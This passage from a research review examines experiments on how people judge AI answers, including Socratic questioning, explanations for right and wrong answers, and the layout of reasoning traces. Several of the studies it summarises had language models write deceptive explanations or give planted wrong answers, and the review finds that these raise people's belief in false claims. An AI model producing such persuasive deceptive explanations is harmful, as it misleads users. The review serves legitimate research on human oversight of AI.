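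The task here differs from the one in Danry and colleagues, so this result is not a failed replication. People can judge whether the failure of one bill rules out other measures using only what is on the screen, but they need outside knowledge to judge the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS. The Socratic question shown with that claim, which was about Nike, helps only those who know that Knight co-founded Nike, and they could probably have rejected the claim without it. The question could even mislead someone who knows more, because Knight's first business imported running shoes from the Japanese firm that later became ASICS.

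Research on repeated falsehoods also suggests that prompting people to think can help them use what they know. People tend to believe a statement more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe an experiment by Brashier and colleagues (2020), who asked participants to act as fact-checkers and concentrate on accuracy. This removed the truth effect for false statements, but only when participants had relevant knowledge.

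The patterns are also hard to compare because each one always came with the same five claims, so nobody saw the claim about Phil Knight with a direct answer, or the one about the Great Wall with a question. Sabouri and colleagues chose claims of similar difficulty, but with only five per pattern, one or two unusual claims could greatly affect a pattern's results. They describe the study as exploratory and the sizes of the gains as rough indications.

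The apparent success of the misleading advice should be interpreted with particular caution. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so someone who called every claim false would have scored 65%, well above participants' accuracy before they got advice. Any advice that makes people suspicious will therefore raise their accuracy, whether or not they get better at telling true from false. Sabouri and colleagues point this out and recommend using equal numbers of true and false claims and reporting accuracy separately for each. They also suggest that accuracy may have improved because people who notice a bad adviser examine the claim more carefully, but the study didn't check whether participants noticed.

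Absurd advice might work simply because some of it contains useful information. The advice about noble gases included the claim that they carry "monatomic glasses", but it also included what participants needed to know, that the gases are odourless and react little. The Socratic question about Nike did not contain the answer. Differences in how much useful information people got could explain much of the pattern in the table, with rhetoric playing a smaller role.

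### A questioning chatbot in three countries

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that combined questions with evidence. The preregistered experiment had about 2,200 participants in the United States, India and Singapore, who had to recognise real photographs with false captions. In one example, a photograph of a 2020 rally for Trump in Amish Ohio carried the claim that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

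Some participants got no correction, while others got links to evidence, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot running Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot asked whether the picture matched the caption, whether the caption matched the evidence, where the claim came from and what the surrounding evidence showed. It took the person's replies into account and gave its verdict only at the end.

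The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true captions from false ones the most, but only by 0.097 standard deviations (*p* = 0.023). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would do better than a randomly chosen person who got no correction about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. All three kinds of correction made people less willing to share false claims, by about 0.12 standard deviations, so the conversation had no obvious advantage over a few links on that measure.

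A week later, participants judged captions without help, and the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. The people who had used it had become worse at the task relative to those who got no correction, most clearly in India and Singapore. In India, this happened even with claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues had hoped that people would learn the checking procedure by going through it, but they suggest that users instead came to trust the chatbot's verdict. The logs contain 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, or about 3.4 per conversation, so many people probably didn't work through all five steps, which may partly explain the result.

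This experiment can't isolate the effect of asking questions either, because the chatbot was also interactive, unlike the written explanation. Conversation itself may have effects, some of them harmful. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 894 people in the United States and India received the same political information either from a chatbot or as a list. Those who used the chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at recognising misinformation. If conversation lowers discernment and questions raise it, the two effects could nearly cancel out in a chatbot that asks questions.

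A single short conversation may be too little to teach anyone a skill, but more practice has not always helped. In a small study by Rani and colleagues, also described by Jaidka and colleagues, 67 people completed a month of conversations with an AI that helped them check news. They were more accurate while they had the AI, but four weeks after losing access they did worse than at the beginning. That AI aimed to persuade people, whereas *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses Socratic questions to teach them, and the effects of teaching might last longer.

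### Whether people want to be asked

Questions take effort to answer, and many people use an AI to save effort. In comments on the rhetorical patterns, participants complained that questions took time and made them doubt answers they had been sure of. One wanted advice with "no additional questions". Another was frustrated by the interpretive alternatives, which began with a correct fact and then raised doubts about it, and learned to read only the fact. Participants found out after each claim whether they had been right, which made it easy to learn which parts of the advice they could safely ignore.

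Participants judged Socratic questioning less harshly in their rankings than in their comments. It ranked in the middle of the eight patterns, not significantly different from the Oracle's direct answers. The interpretive alternatives and the misleading advice came last. People may object less to a single short question than to a series of doubts with no conclusion. Participants also named Socratic questioning among the patterns that made them reflect most, although it didn't improve their accuracy. Their favourite was alternative framing, which included distracting side facts and produced no significant gain. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that designers could offer Socratic questioning as a "reflection mode" that users can switch on.

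In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions to a system that predicts how well different treatments will work for chronic back pain. They showed it to six spine specialists, who mostly thought the questions would not help them reflect on their decisions, because some concerned things they always considered, such as previous surgery, and others things they thought less important, such as the patient's age.

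The specialists did think questions could remind a tired doctor to check something, or show a beginner how the system arrives at its predictions. For example, the system treats previous surgery as a reason against another operation, but a specialist might ignore surgery from 20 years ago. The specialists also thought questions should fit the case, cover something a doctor wouldn't already think of, be possible to answer and act on, come at the right moment and not demand too much. Six interviews can't show whether the questions would improve anyone's decisions, but they do suggest that the value of a question depends on what the reader already knows. A question helps readers who could spot the flaw but haven't looked for it, wastes the time of those who would have spotted it anyway, and can't be answered by those who lack the necessary knowledge.

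The prototype's questions also show how often hints and questions are combined. One question was whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant, and it included the hint that 50 is a warning threshold. Another was whether the prediction had changed the doctor's initial judgement, and why, with no hint. Comparing the whole set with no questions would run into the same problem as in 2023, because only some of the questions contain information for the doctor.

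### When the question is wrong

Questions written by an AI can be based on mistakes. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few mentioned variables that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a browser extension that uses an LLM to find fallacies in online text, had an average detection accuracy of 84%. Newer models probably do better, but they will still sometimes ask about a flaw that isn't there. The 18 people who tried the extension on an online forum became both more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. They may have become more discerning, or they may have doubted good comments along with bad ones.

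A mistaken question could do either more harm than a mistaken verdict or less. Readers may find it easier to answer "yes, it does follow" than to reject an AI's verdict that an argument is invalid. But a question can rest on an unstated false assumption, and leading questions can distort people's memories of events. If people in the 2023 experiment accepted questions more readily than verdicts because they felt the objection was their own, they may accept bad objections more readily too.

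An experiment could test whether asking instead of telling protects people when the AI is wrong. The AI would ask misleading questions about sound arguments. In the master's thesis *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, Danry (2023) studied both AI-framed questioning and people's susceptibility to deceptive AI explanations, which this experiment would combine. For an argument based on a well-run poll, the AI might ask some participants whether two thousand voters can represent millions, and tell others that the argument is invalid because they can't. If both groups reject the sound argument equally often, that would suggest that asking gives no more protection than telling.

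## Experiments that attach explanations to right and wrong AI answers

When an AI gives reasons for a wrong answer, either some of the reasons are false or they don't support the answer, so a careful reader might notice the mistake. Researchers have tested whether readers do by controlling when the AI is right and what accompanies its answer. In most of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The exceptions were mainly experiments where readers could find the mistake using only what was on the screen.

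### How readily people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people follow a chatbot that is wrong half the time. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

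Most participants had a GPT-4o chatbot beside the puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale either way. In the first experiment, 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with one solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

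These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. They opened it on only a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with a chatbot were also more confident than people without one (77% against 65%), and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

Shaw and Nave named this behaviour "cognitive surrender". The data plainly show people adopting the AI's answers, but the lack of scrutiny that the term implies is an inference. Nobody answered before consulting the chatbot, and its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.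 They were therefore wrong about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for people without a chatbot in the first experiment. If the two groups were equally good at puzzles, the chatbot caused only about a third of the errors. A measure of overreliance that took people's first answers into account would be far below 73%.

Shaw and Nave also propose that AI now acts as a "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this theory to managers as a missing part of the two-system picture. But a third system isn't needed to explain the experiments, because the results would look the same if people were just taking advice from a source they thought was good at puzzles.

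In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
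| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. Discernment improved on these puzzles, because people rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. If wrong answers count as the flawed items, *d′* rose from about 0.31 to 1.22. People still followed 58% of the wrong advice.

Since the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that feedback is the more likely explanation. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an LLM, which for some of them argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust this assistant only 21% of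 the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did so 38% of the time. Ordinary users rarely find out this quickly whether a chatbot was right.

Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with a bare statement of which answer was correct. The conversations were much more persuasive, but arguing for the truth gave the LLM an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasons, because conversations also add other things, such as flattery, the tactic most closely associated with success. Shaw and Nave's study can't isolate it either, because every answer their chatbot gave came with a rationale. Isolating it requires comparing a verdict that has an explanation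 with the same verdict without one.

### A false verdict and the reasons for it

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only verdicts ("This is false"), while others saw verdicts with reasons ("This is false because..."). Everyone got a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

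GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", so it produced a deceptive explanation whenever the opening was wrong about the headline. The researchers generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines and kept those that were closest to the headline and least repetitive. After they checked the facts and logic, 28 headlines remained, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ measurably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so the deceptive ones had no obvious advantage in style.

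These are the average ratings after feedback, worked out from the coefficients of the researchers' regression model:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| False verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| False verdict and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

People rated false headlines 0.71 points higher when given a false verdict alone than when given an honest verdict alone. When both verdicts came with explanations, the gap grew by 0.32 points to 1.03, so the verdict accounts for more than two-thirds of it. Deceptive explanations contributed 0.25 points of the increase by raising the ratings of false headlines, and honest explanations contributed the rest by slightly lowering them.

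The effects were reversed for true headlines, where a false verdict lowered belief by 1.01 points compared with an honest one, and explanations widened the gap by another 0.40. The paper's text gives larger figures, 1.72 and 0.72, but these are interaction terms, which measure how much the effects on true headlines differ from the effects on false ones.

The right-hand column of the table shows how much more believable people found true headlines than false ones. Honest explanations increased this difference by 0.22 points. Deceptive ones reduced it by 0.50, which left people finding the false headlines more believable than the true ones. On these figures, an AI that always explains its answers improves people's judgement only if it is right at least 69% of the time, since 0.22 × 0.69 is about equal to 0.50 × 0.31. A good system should easily be right more often than that, but its explanations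 will still do harm when it is wrong. The calculation assumes that explanations for ordinary mistakes are as persuasive as those Danry and colleagues selected.

Deceptive explanations had almost no extra effect when another 610 people judged trivia statements. A false verdict from the AI raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by only another 0.01. Perhaps people had so little other information that they accepted the AI's verdict with or without an explanation. The extra effect found with news headlines may therefore not hold for every kind of claim.

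The paper's title makes a different claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones do. Danry and colleagues base this on how far people moved their ratings after the feedback. Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.29 points further in one comparison and 0.40 in the other. (The text describes these as false and true headlines, while the appendix table labels them headlines and trivia.) But people who already lean the right way have less room to move when the AI agrees with them. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from where people started, rather than from deceptive explanations being more persuasive.

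GPT-3 was already an old model when the paper appeared. Newer models write better explanations, so deceptive ones could well be more persuasive now.

### Explanations that don't support the verdict

Some of the deceptive explanations were also logically invalid, so the verdict wouldn't follow from them even if they were true. In a scenario from the paper's introduction, an AI defends the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by saying that two of the processes involved emit carbon monoxide. Even if that mattered to the climate, other industries could be far worse, so the headline wouldn't follow.

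Deceptive explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines when their logic was invalid. A valid deceptive explanation raised belief by 0.92 points compared with a valid honest one, and the effect was 0.35 points smaller when the explanations were invalid (*p* = 0.02). This suggests that readers can notice bad logic. Danry and colleagues write that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines had no effect on people, but in their model belief still rose by 0.57 points. Most of that rise may come from the false verdict, which people saw whether or not the explanation was valid.

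When the AI argued that a true headline was false, invalid explanations were as persuasive as valid ones. The two were also about equally persuasive for trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that convincing people that something false is true is harder than convincing them that something true is false, and takes better logic.

Even the result for false headlines is uncertain, because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, which was either valid or invalid. Dividing the 28 headlines by truth and by validity leaves only about seven in each group, and the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe. Editing a single explanation so that it no longer supports the verdict would be a cleaner test, although it would be hard to do this without changing the facts in it.

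Participants also answered three questions of the kind that Shaw and Nave used, which test how well people resist tempting answers. Their scores made no significant difference to how strongly false verdicts affected them, with or without explanations, though such a coarse measure could have missed a modest benefit. But in Shaw and Nave's study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, solved more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong.

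The difference between the tasks could explain this. People can work out that a 10-cent ball is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, but they can't work out whether a news event took place just by thinking about it. Reflection can still help them notice when an explanation doesn't support its verdict, but it helps little when the explanation is logically valid and rests on a false fact.

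In Danry and colleagues' model, people who considered themselves knowledgeable lost most of their advantage in judging false headlines when the AI gave a deceptive explanation, but they were no more gullible than anyone else. After a false verdict without an explanation, people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.16 points less. After a deceptive explanation, the difference was only 0.05 points. This result is weaker than Danry and colleagues' warning that such people may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a deceptive explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

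### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of backing up an answer, explanations and links to sources. The 308 participants each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional LLM whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In each set of four, one answer came with nothing else, one with an explanation, one with three links, and one with both. Participants didn't find out whether they or Theta had been right.

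| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more when it was wrong. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

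Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing to support it, 65% wanted to ask one, but only 28% did when the wrong answer came with an explanation. In a real conversation, many of those questions might have uncovered the mistake.

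Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful anyway. Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of their benefit, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. People also clicked slightly less when they had an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users of an actual chatbot can't take for granted.

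Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Another explanation listed skin as containing a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. These arguments are flawed in the strict sense that their premises refute their conclusions, so a reader can see the flaw without outside knowledge.

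People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation didn't contradict itself, 69.7% when it did, and 73.2% when there was no explanation. Some participants described the Brazilian contradiction in their comments and worked out the correct share. But overall, a contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more likely to reject the answer than if they had seen no explanation.

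This result needs some caution. The contradictions arose by accident and were not added by Kim and colleagues, so the comparison is partly between different questions. Three questions are too few to rule out that people would have done better on them even without the contradictions.

### Logic questions from a law-school test

Law School Admission Test (LSAT) questions are closer to everyday argument than trivia questions are. In a typical logical reasoning question, test takers read a short argument and identify what it assumes, what would weaken it or where it goes wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used such questions in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, an influential study of whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), the study's main finding was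 that explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

Bansal and colleagues took their explanations from a commercial guide to the test and shortened them to two sentences at most. The guide explained only why the right answers were right, so they wrote their own explanations for the wrong answers, in the same tone and just as concise. The style of an explanation therefore gave readers few clues about whether the answer was right.

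*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reused these expert explanations and compared them with ChatGPT-5's. Eighty science and engineering students answered ten difficult LSAT questions with four options each, and earned 10 shekels for every right answer. All of them saw ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose six questions that it had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly, so its mistakes were genuine. One group saw only the answers, while the other groups also saw either expert explanations, ChatGPT-5's explanations or the probability it assigned to each option.

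| What came with the AI's answer (20 people each) | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct the AI, a participant had to reject its answer and pick the right one from the other three. People with ChatGPT-5's explanations did this most often, and they were also the most likely to agree with the AI when it was right. They were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. Explanations should ideally have this effect, but Bansal and colleagues found the opposite.

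The probabilities helped little because ChatGPT-5 often assigned near-certainty to wrong answers.

The explanations that worked so well were unusual, though. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, saying what it meant and how it related to the argument, and showed participants the unedited output. So readers apparently saw a comment on every option, including the correct one that the AI had passed over. This is much closer to the contrastive explanations that some interface designers recommend than to an argument for one answer. It could help a reader correct a mistake even if the explanation of the AI's chosen answer was quite persuasive.

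The comments may also have made the questions easier to understand. The participants came from university mailing lists, and the researchers required good English but didn't test it. A plain restatement of each option would help someone struggling with the dense language of the LSAT, whether or not it helped them judge the AI.

Twenty people per group is also very few. The overall advantage of ChatGPT-5's explanations is unlikely to be due to chance, but each group judged only 80 wrong answers. If those judgements were independent, the 20-point gain in corrections over the bare answer would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the 11-point gain over expert explanations only about 1.5. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how many of these questions the students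 could have answered by themselves.

Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They had 27 students answer before seeing any AI output, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

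In a larger experiment on these puzzles, with 100 students, explanations in words again did not improve accuracy. Students who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, because the reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. They acknowledge that the model and the explanations also differed between the two kinds of problem. For the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the best option and give three or four lines of logic for it, which produced a one-sided case. That one-sidedness could matter as much as the difference between words and pictures.

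### Why explanations help in some tasks

An explanation is useful evidence only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

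Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and a reader finds 90% of its explanations convincing when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. A convincing explanation should then raise the reader's confidence in the answer from 60% to only about 63%. If the reader checks the reasons well enough to find only 40% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing, confidence should rise to about 77%. LLMs write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so readers have to rely mostly on checking the reasons to tell the two apart. People who become much more confident after any fluent explanation are treating it as stronger evidence than it is.

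The effort needed to check an explanation helps explain the results. On the LSAT questions, people could test a reason using only what was on the screen, but to test a deceptive explanation of a news headline, they would have had to look up the facts.

Palod and colleagues showed people AI answers that were nearly impossible for them to check. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, so they could roughly follow the problems but rarely solve them. Half the answers were wrong. With a one-sided explanation, participants accepted 75% of right answers, up from 61%, and about 58% of wrong answers, up from about 53%.

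Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations create "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% among those who saw one-sided explanations. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but even more right ones. With only 25 people per group, neither difference is firmly established.

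People don't always check an AI's answer, even when checking is easy. Anyone can add up the price of a bat and a ball, yet participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 73% of the time. They rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they had money at stake and received feedback on their performance. Cohen and colleagues also paid for each right answer, whereas Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, which may be one reason Kim's participants overlooked obvious contradictions. However, Palod and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy, and their participants still had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

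The experiments also differ in how the AI came to be wrong. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 argue for a false verdict and then picked the most relevant results. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the incorrect answer was correct. Both methods produce a case for a conclusion chosen in advance, as a dishonest or careless system might. Cohen and colleagues (in both the LSAT and visual puzzle studies) and Palod and colleagues (with exam problems) instead used mistakes that a model had made by itself. A reader may be able to spot such a mistake, for example from a step that doesn't follow, but it may also be one that people tend to make themselves. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of error on the same questions, so it is unclear whether experiments with deceptive explanations overstate or understate the risk from a model's own mistakes.

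## Experiments that vary the length and layout of displayed reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to more than a hundred steps, with false starts and corrections, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Readers still have to check it as an argument, and AI companies decide how much of it they see. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead of the raw text.

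Raw reasoning traces are hard to follow. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were long and repetitive and that they lost track of which premises supported which conclusions. Other researchers have tested whether plans, diagrams, highlights or shorter text help people find mistakes. Some of these changes probably do, but the experiments are small and partly contradict each other, and the layout people like best is often not the one that helps them most.

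### Plain chains and plans

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 students look for planted errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had laid out in six ways. The most important comparison is between a plain chain of steps and a plan followed by its execution. Their instructions to the model included a small problem: Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so how many do they have together?

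| Plain chain | Plan, then execution |
|---|---|
| Elsa has 5 apples. | Plan: work out how many apples Anna has. |
| Anna has 2 more, so she has 5 + 2 = 7. | Plan: add Anna's apples to Elsa's. |
| Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. | Execution: Anna has 5 + 2 = 7. |
| | Execution: together they have 5 + 7 = 12. |

In a third format, GPT-5 split the problem into smaller questions ("How many apples does Anna have?") and answered them in order. In the other three formats, it answered without being asked for reasoning, took the majority answer from several attempts, or filled in a general template for that type of problem.

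Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved in all six formats, then changed a calculation or a premise in some of the traces. Each student saw one problem in all six formats, with some versions flawed and others correct. For each version, the student picked the faulty step or answered "no error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Noticed an error in a flawed trace | Of those who picked a step, picked the right one | False alarms on correct traces | Voted most helpful overall |
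|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Majority of several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
| No request for reasoning | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |

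Students noticed nearly all the errors in every format. They distinguished flawed traces from correct ones about equally well with the plain chain (*d′* about 2.8) and the plan (about 2.6). The difference in false alarms was only three responses.

The formats differed much more in how often students found the error. If the judgements were independent, a gap as large as the one between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 would arise by chance about once in 250 experiments. But six formats make 15 pairs, so a gap this large in one of them is less surprising.

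The plan may also have done worse because its errors carry over into the execution. If the plan wrongly says to subtract 2 from Elsa's apples, the execution correctly computes 5 − 2 = 3, and a reader could reasonably blame either step. The data offer slight evidence of this ambiguity. Of the 12 students who found the faulty step in a plan, none gave the error type that Lim and colleagues had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain chain.

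Two features of the design make the results harder to apply elsewhere. Each student saw the same problem six times, so an altered step would stand out against the other versions, which may be why students noticed so many errors. GPT-5 also wrote a new trace for each format, so the formats differed in length, wording and detail as well as layout, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment is better evidence that people can notice that there is an error without finding where it is. A student who senses that something is wrong with a plan but blames the wrong step would get little help from asking the AI to fix that step.

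### What people prefer

Students voted the plan the most helpful format, but only by 13 votes to 11. If this vote were the only evidence, the mismatch between preference and performance would depend on a margin of two students.

When asked which format made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 students chose the plan and 4 chose the plain chain. But 16 said the plain chain made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, compared with 6 for the plan. So the students had some idea of what helped them catch mistakes, even though the plan made more of them feel sure of their decision. The format with smaller questions got the most votes for critical evaluation and for locating errors. Students did locate errors well with it, but they also raised the most false alarms.

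### Short, medium and long explanations

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that explanations can be too short or too long for people to catch mistakes. They adapted 15 items from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking, and had GPT-5 analyse each item and give a yes-or-no conclusion. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, and seven of the 15 contained planted errors. Twenty-four professionals judged whether each output was correct.

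These are the estimates from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Length of output | Flawed outputs rejected | Correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The large apparent advantage of medium-length outputs is weak evidence that length made the difference. Friedman and colleagues sorted the 15 outputs by word count afterwards and divided them into thirds, so each item had only one length. Only seven outputs were flawed, so each third contained two or three of them on average, and one medium-length item with an obvious mistake could produce most of the effect. Their model allows for some items being harder than others, but with so few items it can't reliably separate difficulty from length.

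The intervals are also wide, and the one for medium outputs overlaps both of the others. They may still understate the uncertainty, because the model as described doesn't account for some participants being more careful than others. The "long" outputs were only a paragraph, so the study provides little evidence about traces that go on for pages.

The planted errors were also unusual, because Friedman and colleagues left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion. One item asks whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech wasn't always important to democracy. GPT-5's explanation is that the statement is about the present, not history, so its answer is "no". Changing that "no" to "yes" would give the kind of error they planted.

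A reader can catch such an error by comparing the last line with the lines above it, and some did. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Yet at short and long lengths, people accepted most of the outputs that contradicted themselves. When the outputs were short, people rejected 25% of the flawed ones and 28% of the correct ones, so they weren't telling the two apart. This fits what Kim and colleagues found when an explanation's figures contradicted its answer about the population of Brazil. These results are little evidence of whether people would catch a bad step in the middle of an argument.

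### Changing the display but not the reasoning

Two other experiments kept the reasoning the same and varied only how it appeared on screen, which is a better test of layout.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 students to see solutions to school maths problems in one of four displays: ordinary text, text with coloured highlights that appeared one step at a time, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram with arrows between the quantities. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong.

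| Display | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

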